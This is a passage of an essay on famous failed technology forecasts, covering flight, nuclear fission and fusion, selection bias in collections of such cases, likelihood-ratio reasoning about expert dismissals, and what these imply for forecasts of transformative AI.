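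Newcomb also imagined a speed of several hundred feet per second. The Wrights' longest flight of 1903 lasted 59 seconds and, according to American Heritage, covered over half a mile through the air, an airspeed of about 45 feet per second. Because the plane flew into a strong wind, it covered only 852 feet of ground, at about 14 feet per second, or ten miles an hour.

Newcomb also thought that an engine failure would be fatal, but a flying machine can glide without power. Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides in Germany in the 1890s with no engine. Newcomb was right that flying was dangerous, since one of those glides killed Lilienthal in 1896.

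In his most quoted sentence, Simon Newcomb ruled out any combination of known substances, machinery and forces that would make a practicable machine in which people could fly long distances. In his 1906 book he called this demonstration as complete as that of "any physical fact". The short flights of 1903 did not strictly refute him, because his claim was limited to long distances. But by October 1905, the year before the book came out, the Wrights were staying up for half an hour at a time.

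Newcomb also sounded less hopeful in the revision. According to Today in Science History, he wrote in the 1903 article that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to see natural forces that would let us fly between continents. In the book, he wrote only that this was "not impossible".

He did better with airships. He suggested a rigid one at least 200 feet across and four or five times as long, with a light frame. The *Hindenburg*, which Germany completed in 1936, was 804 feet long and 135 feet across.

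### Kelvin's letter and the million years

The physicist Lord Kelvin appears on most lists of people who were wrong about flight, usually with the sentence "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, dates it to 1895 but gives no source, and no original has turned up.

Kelvin's letter of 8 December 1896 is much better evidence. Pritchard transcribes it and reproduces the handwritten original in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow (1860-1937)*. Baden-Powell, an army officer who experimented with kites that could lift a man, had invited Kelvin to join the Aeronautical Society. Kelvin answered that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from the trials he had heard of.

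Kelvin's letter is authentic and clear, but it contains no argument. He was turning down an invitation to a society close to collapse, with fewer than forty members, five guineas in the bank, and six of its eleven council members newly resigned. He did not call flight impossible or say when it might come. The letter is good evidence that an eminent physicist thought the field hopeless seven years before the Wrights flew, but it doesn't show whether he had studied the problem.

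The *New York Times* went much further. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had built a full-size flying machine with $50,000 from the US Army. On 7 October 1903 his assistant Charles Manly tried to fly it from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it fell straight into the river. Two days later the paper's unsigned editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need between one million and ten million years to build a machine that could really fly.

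The writer based these figures on birds, assuming that one with rudimentary wings would need a thousand years to become a good flier and one with no wings would need ten thousand. Because a machine, unlike a bird, cannot help by trying to fly, the writer multiplied both figures by a thousand, without explaining the choice of multiplier. Even then, somebody would have to change "the existing relation between weight and strength in inorganic materials", as IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* quotes the passage.

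People often cite this editorial as one of the worst forecasts ever made, since the Wrights flew 69 days after it appeared, but its figures were plainly a joke at Langley's expense. The writer's one serious point was that no workshop could build a machine as precisely as the mathematics required. The Wrights needed less precision than he supposed, because their pilot could correct the machine's balance in the air.

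### Langley and the Wrights

Langley tried again on 8 December 1903, and his machine broke up at launch. He blamed the launching gear, while many later engineers have blamed a weak frame. Either fault would explain the failure without showing that powered flight was impossible. At the time, though, the failure looked like strong evidence against flight, because Langley was an eminent scientist with public money and his machine had an excellent petrol engine of about 50 horsepower.

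Langley's earlier success was better evidence. In 1896 his unmanned steam-powered model, which weighed more than ten kilograms, flew for about 90 seconds and covered over half a mile. Bell photographed the flight. Five years later, Newcomb wrote that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, thought an engine would be useless until a pilot could balance and steer, so they learned on gliders first. They controlled roll by twisting the wings, and later linked the twisting to a movable rudder. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, each ending on ground as high as its starting point.

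### "Not for fifty years"

Wilbur Wright was as well placed as anyone to forecast powered flight. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, which *Failures in technology forecasting* quotes, he admitted telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Quotewise, a quotation website, prints a longer version in which he calls this a demonstration of his "impotence as a prophet", but gives no source for it.

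So the evidence is a recollection, seven years later, of a private remark, and other accounts differ. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Wilbur predicted that people would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime, while Orville remembered him saying "Not within a thousand years". Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so "fifty years" and "not in our lifetime" are roughly the same prediction, but the one Orville remembered is far longer.

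Aird suggests three ways the remark might not have been a real forecast. Wilbur may have invented it to make a better story, misremembered it, or said it in frustration without meaning it as an estimate. Commenters on the post replied that these were only possibilities, and that Aird had no evidence against the plain reading.

The circumstances suggest that Wilbur spoke out of frustration. The 1901 glider produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated, and it sometimes turned the wrong way when they twisted the wings. Flying, an aviation magazine, quotes Wilbur's later recollection that when they left Kitty Hawk that year "we doubted we would ever resume our experiments". This makes it likely that he said something gloomy, but less likely that he had worked out a number.

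That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, tested small model wings and found that the published figures they had relied on were misleading. In September and October 1902 they made between 700 and 1,000 glides with a new machine, the longest over 600 feet. In March 1903 they applied for a patent on their control system, nine months before they flew with an engine. If Wilbur's remark was a forecast, he abandoned it within about a year, after he had better data.

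### Doubts that outlasted the flight

Many people still doubted powered flight after 1903. The FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* describes the first newspaper reports as second-hand and largely inaccurate, and credits a beekeeping journal with the first complete account. The Wright brothers added to the doubt when they stopped flying in late 1905, and they did not fly again until 1908. The Henry Ford's *The Wrights* explains that they stopped because they feared rivals would copy their designs.

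Ernest Archdeacon, a leading member of the Aéro-Club de France, said in November 1907 that he doubted "more and more" whether the Wrights had been the first to fly. Chanute drew Wilbur's attention to these remarks in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*. According to Dayton History Books, when Wilbur prepared to fly in France in August 1908, Archdeacon sat in the grandstand explaining what was wrong with the design. The French doubts ended after Wilbur flew.

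In October 1908, the Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* reported that Newcomb still did not believe aviation had made great practical progress. Three years later, Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's own demonstration against him.

Archdeacon's doubts were more reasonable than they look now, because the Wrights made an extraordinary claim and refused to demonstrate their aircraft to anyone who had not agreed to buy it. But he was wrong about something that had already happened, so his mistake should not count as a failed forecast.

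### What Rutherford called moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus and head of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *The Times* reported the next day that he had called splitting atoms a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy, and had said that anyone who looked to it for power was "talking moonshine". The paper summarised his speech, and other papers worded the sentence differently, but "moonshine" is well attested.

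Ernest Rutherford was right that the methods he knew for splitting atoms used far more energy than they released. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, physicists at the Cavendish Laboratory, had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, a unit of energy used for single particles, and a proton needed only a few hundred thousand to cause one. But at 250,000 electronvolts, only about one proton in a billion split an atom. The experimenters therefore had to put in 250 trillion electronvolts for every 17 million released, or about 15 million times as much energy as they got out.

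No improvement to the beam was likely to close a gap that large, because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, and most protons lose their energy to electrons before they hit a nucleus.

Rutherford's calculation assumed that the experimenter had to supply the energy for every split. That would be false if one split could cause the next. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered at the Cavendish in 1932, made this conceivable. It has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it, and even a slow neutron can enter it. But in 1933 nobody knew of a nucleus that would split when a neutron hit it and release more neutrons than it took in.

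### Szilard's idea

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year, was living in London. He later recalled that he read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper and was irritated, as he always was when experts said something could not be done. He thought about it as he walked through the city, and while crossing Southampton Row it occurred to him that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction if there was enough of it in one place.

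Writers often date this to the morning after the speech. Newspapers reported the speech on 12 September, so that is the earliest possible date, but Szilard's recollection does not give the exact day. Ord concedes in a footnote quoted in *Failures in technology forecasting* that there is some debate over the timing and how much of the problem Szilard had solved. The firmest evidence is a patent application from the spring of 1934 in which he described a chain reaction.

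Szilard still had to find an element that could sustain a chain reaction, which was the hardest part. He spent years on candidates such as beryllium and indium, but none worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining the patent. Chemists in Berlin discovered the reaction he needed, nuclear fission, that same week.

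Ord calls Rutherford's prediction partly self-defeating because Szilard said that Rutherford had provoked him. Aird thinks this makes the prediction's failure less surprising, since it was not just a coincidence that the idea came soon afterward. A reader replied that it makes technology look even less predictable, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire a discovery.

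Both accounts may overstate the effect of Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction had no practical use until other people, who were not following his work, discovered fission. After that, a group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie also began looking for a chain reaction. Szilard mattered a great deal from 1939 on, because he pressed for government support and for very pure graphite. But it is hard to argue that atomic energy would not have been developed if Rutherford had kept quiet.

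The historian John Jenkins suggested in 2011 that Rutherford did not mean what he said and was hiding his fear that atomic energy could become a weapon. Maurice Hankey, the secretary to the British cabinet, recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him some years earlier to keep an eye on the subject. Ord responds that the public statements of leading authorities would be untrustworthy either way. Aird accepts this only when experts have a reason to hide their views.

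Hankey's story shows that Rutherford did not rule out nuclear energy, but it does not prove that he was lying in Leicester. He could honestly have thought that the known methods were hopeless and that the government should still watch for new ones. The numbers of 1933 supported his public statement, so there is no need to explain it by a hidden motive.

### Fission and the spare neutrons

In December 1938 in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms, so the result made no sense if neutrons could only chip small pieces off a nucleus. Over Christmas in Sweden, Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split into two large parts and released about 200 million electronvolts.

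The discovery of nuclear fission surprised the leading experts. Fermi had bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and must have split some of it, but he thought he had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Hardly anyone took her seriously, and she did not test the idea herself.

Fission alone did not make a chain reaction possible. That depended on how many neutrons came out of each split and what happened to them:

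k = neutrons released per fission × share of them that cause another fission

The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Over a hundred generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 27 with k at 0.9 and grow to about 14 billion with k at 1.1. Rutherford's loss of 15 million to one no longer mattered, because the uranium would supply all but the first few neutrons.

### Fermi's ten percent

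Fermi spoke of a "remote possibility" in early 1939, during the few weeks when physicists knew about fission but had not yet found that it releases spare neutrons. He had just moved to Columbia University in New York. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist there, to warn Fermi that a chain reaction might lead to bombs. The account of what followed comes from Szilard's later recollections, and nobody seems to have written it down at the time.

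Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, and that a chain reaction could then perhaps be made. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote possibility", and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of ...". If a doctor told him he had a ten percent chance of dying of pneumonia, he said, it would get his attention.

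We can't judge from one case whether ten percent was a good forecast. A reader who disputed Aird's defence of Fermi argued that the exact figure is a distraction. Four years before he ran the first reactor, Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, so most of the information needed to settle the question must have been unavailable to him.

This was true when he spoke, but not for long. In March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn at Columbia and Joliot-Curie's group in Paris found that fission releases spare neutrons. The kind of uranium that splits most easily releases an average of about 2.4 per fission. Fermi was measuring them too. The four years in Ord's version suggest that Fermi stayed wrong until shortly before the reactor ran, but the main reason for his doubt disappeared within weeks.

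The same reader argued more convincingly that someone who privately gives an event a ten percent chance but publicly calls it remote misleads listeners almost as badly as someone who gets the probability wrong. Fermi meant ten percent by "remote", which Rabi learned only because he asked. Fermi is also supposed to have said that useful power from fission was fifty years away, but that remark circulates without a source.

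### From the reactor to Hiroshima

The remaining work was mostly engineering, though very difficult. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Most of the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Fermi and Szilard planned to spread lumps of uranium through a large pile of graphite, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium-235. The graphite had to be extremely pure, because even traces of boron would absorb too many neutrons.

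The pile in Chicago contained nearly 400 tons of graphite and about 50 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. On 2 December 1942 it reached a k of about 1.0006. It produced only half a watt, but it demonstrated that a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction was possible.

A bomb needed either plutonium, which reactors make from uranium-238, or nearly pure uranium-235. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, thought in 1939 that separating enough uranium-235 would take an industrial effort on the scale of a whole country. He was roughly right about the effort. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Bohr's mistake, like Woolley's about the Moon, was to think that nobody would pay for it. The United States tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with a uranium bomb on 6 August.

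### Who was surprised

The people who built each technology were expecting it by the time it arrived. The Wrights had filed for their patent, and Fermi had measured the neutrons as the pile grew and predicted at which layer of graphite it would start to run. Wilbur's serious doubts dated from about two years earlier, and Fermi's from nearly four. In a passage that Aird quotes, Yudkowsky likewise acknowledges that three months before the reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it impossible or decades away, because by then he saw how to do it.

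The public had more warning of atomic energy than the shock of Hiroshima suggests. Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, and on 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* put uranium's promise as a source of power on its front page. News then became scarce, as American physicists began withholding their results in 1940 and the government later asked newspapers not to mention the subject. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that his Western colleagues had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that their work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

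The bomb was also kept secret within the American government. Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president in April 1945, and most people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know its purpose. *Failures in technology forecasting* points out that the British, German and Soviet governments had their own programmes, so people outside the American project also took the bomb seriously. In 2020, Aird also thought that AI research was much more open than wartime physics, which would make the bomb a poor guide to how much warning outsiders would get of advances in AI.

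Expertise did not prevent people from misjudging the atomic bomb, whether or not they knew about the secret project. According to Truman, his chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, told him, as an expert on explosives, that the bomb would never go off. Werner Heisenberg, who had led much of the German work on uranium, was being held with nine other captured German scientists, including Hahn, at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence had hidden microphones. When he heard the news from Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August 1945, he said that he did not believe a word of it.

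## What a list of famous failures can and cannot show

The signed statements of Newcomb and Spencer Jones prove that dismissals can be wrong, even without the doubtful quotations. Showing that dismissals are often wrong, or that a dismissed technology is likely to arrive soon, requires counting the dismissals that held up as well as those that failed.

### Ten failures and two arrival rates

Suppose a historian has found ten technologies that arrived within fifty years of an expert dismissing them. If experts dismissed 20 technologies in all, half of them arrived in that time, but if they dismissed 1,000, only 1% did. The other 10 or 990 dismissals are hard to find because people rarely reprint an expert's doubts about a technology that never worked.

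This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises from choosing cases by their outcomes. It affects how close to the invention the wrong forecasts seem to fall, as well as how often forecasts seem to be wrong. Suppose that every year a different engineer says a certain machine will not work within the next ten years, and that the machine first works after a hundred years. Ninety of the hundred engineers were right. The ten who were wrong all spoke in the last decade, the last of them less than a year before the machine worked. A writer looking for a striking example would quote that last engineer, much as writers quote the *Independent* article that Newcomb published eight weeks before the Wrights flew.

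### Aird's critique

Michael Aird raised the problem of selection in *Failures in technology forecasting*, a response to Ord and Yudkowsky. He largely agreed with their conclusions and objected only to how much weight they put on their four examples: Rutherford on atomic energy, Fermi on the chain reaction, Wilbur Wright on flight, and the public's surprise at the atomic bomb. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all drew on this set, so reading the same stories in all three writers' work adds no new cases. Aird guessed that the writers had influenced one another.

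Aird also thought each case was less clear than it looked. For example, Fermi meant ten percent by "remote possibility", and work on the bomb was kept secret during the war. Aird also searched for the first and last quotations in a list about flight that Yudkowsky had linked to. The first seemed genuine, but for the last he found only other pages that repeated it without a source.

Four cases would be a small sample even if all of them were clear, but Aird was more concerned with how the writers had found them. They might have searched for failures, remembered failures that other people had searched for, or picked the ones that suited their point from a larger number they knew. None of these methods gives a representative sample. Aird compared two extreme possibilities, that experts' technology forecasts are right 99% of the time and that they are right 1% of the time. People who look for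 failures will find four good examples almost as easily if the figure is 99% as if it is 1%, so finding them does little to show which is true.

A small calculation supports his point. Suppose experts have made 1,000 dismissals. One researcher draws four at random, and all four are wrong. Another searches all 1,000 for mistakes and finds at least four. The table gives the chance of each result for different error rates.

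| Share of dismissals that are wrong | Four drawn at random are all wrong | A full search finds at least four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in a trillion | 2% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| 50% | 6% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 96% | Almost 100% |

Four mistakes would be overwhelming evidence against an error rate of 1% if they turned up in a random draw, but they are no evidence against it if they came from a full search, though they still count against a rate of 0.1%. Aird took this into account. He thought the famous cases should change the minds only of people who started out believing that experts are almost certainly right, and he suspected that many people believe this without saying so.

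Some examples are clearer, such as Newcomb's articles, the Spencer Jones editorial and Woolley's review of 1936. They weaken his suggestion that writers may keep returning to the same murky examples because clear ones are hard to find, though he said he had not searched.

Writers who trust forecasts also select their cases. In a review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible were purely anecdotal. People who think it is feasible list a few forecasts that look prescient in hindsight, while those who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly.

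### The replies to Aird

Several readers argued with Aird under his post, and one defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. Someone with no idea how heavy a gram is can learn a lot about the weight of jelly babies by weighing one from the packet. The reader thought that a few confident dismissals shortly before a success were informative in the same way. Aird accepted the point about sample size but thought representativeness mattered more here, and he was right. The jelly baby is informative because it was picked from the packet at random. The heaviest one the factory ever made would be a poor guide to the weight of the rest.

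The reader who took Rutherford's effect on Szilard as a sign of technology's unpredictability also argued that if dismissing a technology regularly prompted someone to prove the dismissal wrong, the situation would be worse than Ord and Yudkowsky feared. The most confident denials would then tend to point to the greatest dangers.

Aird largely conceded the point about Rutherford. He still doubted that forecasts generally backfire, and expected random error and a weak tendency towards accuracy to outweigh the effect. But he had already noted that the Rutherford story is still just as strong a warning for AI in particular, because a researcher who hears that AGI is far off may set out to prove the speaker wrong. Yudkowsky had noticed the same risk at the conference where he asked a panel what could not be done within two years. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was in the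 room, and the panellists knew that he might have his staff do whatever they named.

The reader who thought Fermi's "remote" was misleading gave a modern example from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The reader argued that people would treat the subject very differently if everyone knew that such language meant a ten percent chance. But the reader doubted that most experts who talk this way would give a figure as high as ten percent if asked.

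That doubt matters to anyone who has to act on the word "remote". Suppose half the experts who use it mean 10% and the other half mean 0.1%. A listener who can't tell them apart should take "remote" to mean about 5%. Aird pointed out that asking for a number, as Rabi did, solves the problem if the expert has a good estimate but has expressed it badly. If the estimate itself is bad, a number may make matters worse by leading people to rely on a figure that is precise but wrong.

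In the most useful reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI scenario *AI 2027*, argued that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only about 100 important technological advances, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important advances took almost the whole world by surprise. The chance that the next one will do so should therefore be at least about 2%. He thought both might belong in the top 20, which would raise the figure to 10%. Aird called this a good point that he had not considered.

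Kokotajlo's argument works because it supplies the total that the quotation lists lack. The 2% is a minimum because nobody has checked whether the other 98 were surprises too, but it is a rough one. Kokotajlo admitted he had no principled way to judge importance, and with only two cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, even if the hundred were a fair sample. It is also debatable whether the two were complete surprises, since Langley's models flew in 1896 and physicists published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939.

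More importantly, all 100 of his advances arrived, so his figure does not measure the share of dismissed technologies that succeeded, which is what we need to forecast human-level AI.

Another reader complained that Aird could always find a reason not to count a failed prediction, because any forecast might be a joke, a misquotation or an outburst of frustration. The reader doubted that the famous cases were more likely to have these problems than the average twentieth-century prediction. Aird said the comment had improved his thinking. A fair test would apply the same rules to failures and successes, and would settle questions such as whether private remarks count before looking at the outcomes.

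### How far a dismissal should move a forecast

Even if nobody knows how often dismissals fail, it is possible to work out what someone would need to know, and how to use it. The tool is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a technology will arrive within some stated period, and the evidence is that experts have dismissed it:

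likelihood ratio = share of arriving technologies that experts dismiss ÷ share of non-arriving technologies that experts dismiss

odds after the dismissal = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 25% chance of arriving within fifty years, or odds of 1 to 3, and experts then dismiss it. Suppose also that experts dismiss 40% of the technologies that arrive within fifty years and 80% of those that do not. These figures are invented too. The likelihood ratio is 40/80, or one half, so the dismissal halves the odds to 1 to 6, which lowers the forecast to one in seven, or about 14%.

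Counting makes the same result easier to see. Of 400 technologies like this one, 100 arrive and 300 do not. Experts dismiss 40 of the 100 that arrive and 240 of the 300 that don't, so 40 of the 280 dismissed technologies arrive, or about 14%. Experts don't dismiss the other 120, and 60 of those arrive, so the absence of a dismissal would have raised the forecast to 50%.

The experts in this example dismiss two out of every five technologies that go on to succeed, and their 40 mistakes could fill a long book. A dismissal from these unreliable experts is still evidence against arrival, because they are twice as likely to dismiss a technology that fails as one that succeeds. It would carry no information only if they were equally likely to dismiss both. The next table keeps the 25% starting point and the 80% dismissal rate for technologies that do not arrive, and changes only the dismissal rate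 for those that do.

| Share of arriving technologies that experts dismiss | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/8 | 4% |
| 40% | 1/2 | 14% |
| 72% | 9/10 | 23% |
| 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 90% | 9/8 | 27% |

Yudkowsky thinks "far off" expresses the same state of mind whether a technology is two years away or fifty, which implies a likelihood ratio close to one. If he is right, forecasters should ignore such statements and neither raise nor lower their estimates because of them.

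Clarke's Law requires a scientist's dismissal to be much stronger evidence that a thing will happen. The law says that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong", which might mean a 90% chance that it will happen. Raising a forecast from 25% to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 27. If such scientists dismissed 81% of the things that later happened, they could dismiss only 3% of those that did not. To be that selective, they would have to understand technology remarkably well. The law is easier to believe if Clarke had in mind only things that no law of nature forbids and that people badly want. If 90% of those happen whether or not a scientist dismisses them, the law is true, but the dismissal is not evidence that they will happen.

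Several dismissals are stronger evidence than one only if the experts reached them independently. In the first example, three independent dismissals would cut the odds to an eighth of their starting value and the forecast to 4%. If two of the experts were only repeating the third, the forecast should stay at 14%.

All of this applies to someone who has to take the expert's word. Anyone who can check the expert's reasoning, as readers could with Bickerton's argument against rockets, should check it instead.

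To measure a real likelihood ratio, researchers would need a list of technologies that experts had sorted into likely and unlikely before anyone knew which would arrive. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener came close in their 1967 book on the year 2000. They listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century and, as Open Philanthropy notes, added 25 that they considered less likely but important. Comparing how many from each list arrived would show how informative their sorting was, though "less likely" is much milder than a dismissal. They were too confident in the first list. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the 100 forecasts to be good and timely, so failed endorsements are also easy to find.

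### Probability and stakes

Ord's argument in *The Precipice* does not depend on most dismissals being wrong. He accepts that dismissals should lower a forecast, from 25% to 14% in the example, but not that they justify ignoring the danger.

The reasoning depends on a comparison of costs. A precaution is worth taking if

probability that the technology arrives × loss the precaution would then prevent > cost of the precaution

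At a 25% chance of danger, a precaution is worth taking if the loss it prevents is more than four times its cost, and at 14% the loss has to be more than seven times the cost. That difference hardly matters for a danger that might kill everyone, so a dismissal that lowers the forecast from 25% to 14% may leave the decision unchanged. The same drop could easily change an investor's decision about whether to fund a company.

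A sceptic who wants the danger ignored therefore needs dismissals to be extremely reliable. To bring 25% down to 0.1%, experts would have to be 333 times as likely to dismiss a technology that failed as one that arrived. If they dismissed 80% of failures, they could dismiss only about one success in 400. Kokotajlo's estimate of how often successes took people by surprise is useful here. If experts dismissed even 2% of the important technologies that arrived, and all of those that did not, the likelihood ratio would be one in fifty. A dismissal could then lower a forecast of 25% only to about 0.7%, and a precaution would still be worthwhile if it prevented a loss 150 times its cost. The best use anyone can make of the famous failures is to set a rough limit on how much a dismissal should reassure us.

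Ord's conclusion still depends on two things that the history of dismissals cannot supply. First, there must be some reason to think the technology has a fair chance of arriving. Experts have also dismissed perpetual motion machines, which are not worth preparing for, however large the possible loss, because their starting probability is practically zero. Ord took his starting point for AGI from surveys of researchers. Second, there must be a precaution that works and does not do comparable harm. Speaking to Wiblin (2026), Ord favoured a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. But such a ban could backfire if it left many developers just below the threshold, ready to race as soon as it ended.

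The argument from stakes also gives no dates, since a 14% chance within fifty years could lie mostly in the first decade or mostly in the last. Ord bases his own forecast, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), on the persistent disagreement among informed people rather than on old stories about flight and fission. He concludes that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between three and a hundred years from now. He defines transformative AI as a system that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, a higher bar than human-level AI.

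He compares officials who pick a convenient date from that range to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also think it may not. Ord wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but he worries that people who already work on AI safety may be making the opposite mistake by betting on it. If they name an early year and it passes quietly, others may dismiss their whole case. They may also neglect work that takes time to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five.

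## Technologies that did not come, or came much later than promised

The famous lists leave out the dismissals that held up and the experts who were too hopeful. The table below includes both. An endorsement means that qualified people said publicly that a technology would work, or probably would. Each technology has thirty years from the date of the judgement to arrive.

| | Arrived within 30 years | Did not arrive within 30 years |
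|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | Powered flight (Newcomb 1901, flown 1903); nuclear energy (Rutherford 1933, first reactor 1942); crewed spaceflight (Woolley 1936, Gagarin 1961) | Babbage's computer (his biographer about 1883, working computers in the 1940s); cold fusion (most physicists 1989, still absent) |
| Experts endorsed it | Satellites (the White House 1955, Sputnik 1957); nuclear submarines (the US Navy in the late 1940s, the *Nautilus* 1955) | Fusion power (1955 and 1958, no power plant yet); nuclear-powered aircraft (1948, never flown) |

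These cases are not a random sample, so counting the entries in each cell would not give a base rate. The promises of human-level AI that researchers made in the 1960s also belong in the bottom right cell.

### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun does. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot before they move fast enough to join, and stay hot and dense long enough for many of them to collide. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, so physicists knew that people could cause fusion, but they did not know how to control it. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way within two decades.

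In 1957, British scientists thought they had begun to produce controlled fusion. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, passed a very large current through deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the current's magnetic field squeezed the hot gas away from the walls. Fusing deuterium should produce neutrons, and by the end of August each pulse was giving off about a million.

In January 1958 Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, presented the results to 400 reporters. Rutherford had Cockcroft's experiments on lithium in mind when he spoke of moonshine. When the reporters asked whether the neutrons really came from fusion, Cockcroft eventually said he was "90 percent certain", according to *Sixty years ago*, an article from ITER, the international fusion project in France. The newspapers promised fuel for millions of years. *Nature* was hardly more careful. Its editorial, which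 Austin quotes, announced the "successful control of the thermonuclear reaction" and congratulated everyone concerned.

ITER's *Back to the future* recounts how the hopes collapsed a few months later. Fusion caused by heat alone would send out neutrons with much the same energy in every direction, but the energy of ZETA's neutrons varied with direction. The gas had twisted about inside the ring, creating electric fields that drove a few nuclei into slower ones. Rutherford had rightly dismissed collisions of this kind as a source of power. Cockcroft withdrew the claim in May.

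One wrong answer at 90% does not show that Cockcroft was badly calibrated, just as one surprise at 10% does not show that Fermi was. It is more worrying that the reporters got a probability from Cockcroft and then printed the story as fact. Rabi had also got a number from Fermi, but he took it seriously.

They could also have asked how much work remained. Even if the neutrons had come from heat, ZETA would have been far from a power plant. Cockcroft claimed a temperature of five million degrees, and the machines that companies now hope to turn into power plants need over a hundred million.

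Researchers measure how far they have come with a ratio called Q:

Q = fusion energy released ÷ energy delivered to the fuel

In 1997 JET, a European machine in England, reached a Q of about 0.67. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, was the first to pass 1. On 5 December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a pellet of fuel, which released 3.15, for a Q of about 1.5. Power Magazine's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy* calls this milestone ignition. In August 2026 the facility was still the only machine to have reached it, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a blog post from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that hopes to be next.

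The 2022 result was a long way from useful power, because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver those 2.05. A plant has to run its own lasers before it can sell any electricity:

Q × share of heat turned into electricity × share of electricity turned into laser light > 1

Even with far better lasers that turn 10% of their electricity into light, a fusion plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity would need a Q (the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered to the target) above 25 to break even.

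As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies a grid. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a ring-shaped magnetic machine in Massachusetts that should release more energy from fusion than is used to heat its fuel. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reported in July that the company had raised $4 billion in total, about 30% of what the industry has raised. The company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was about 80% complete but had no update on when it would be finished.

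The company plans to follow SPARC with a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia. CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon* reports that the company wants to deliver power in the 2030s and has applied for a grid connection, which will take years to approve. Some experts CNN mentions think fusion power is still many years away. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that another company, Helion, promises Microsoft electricity by 2028.

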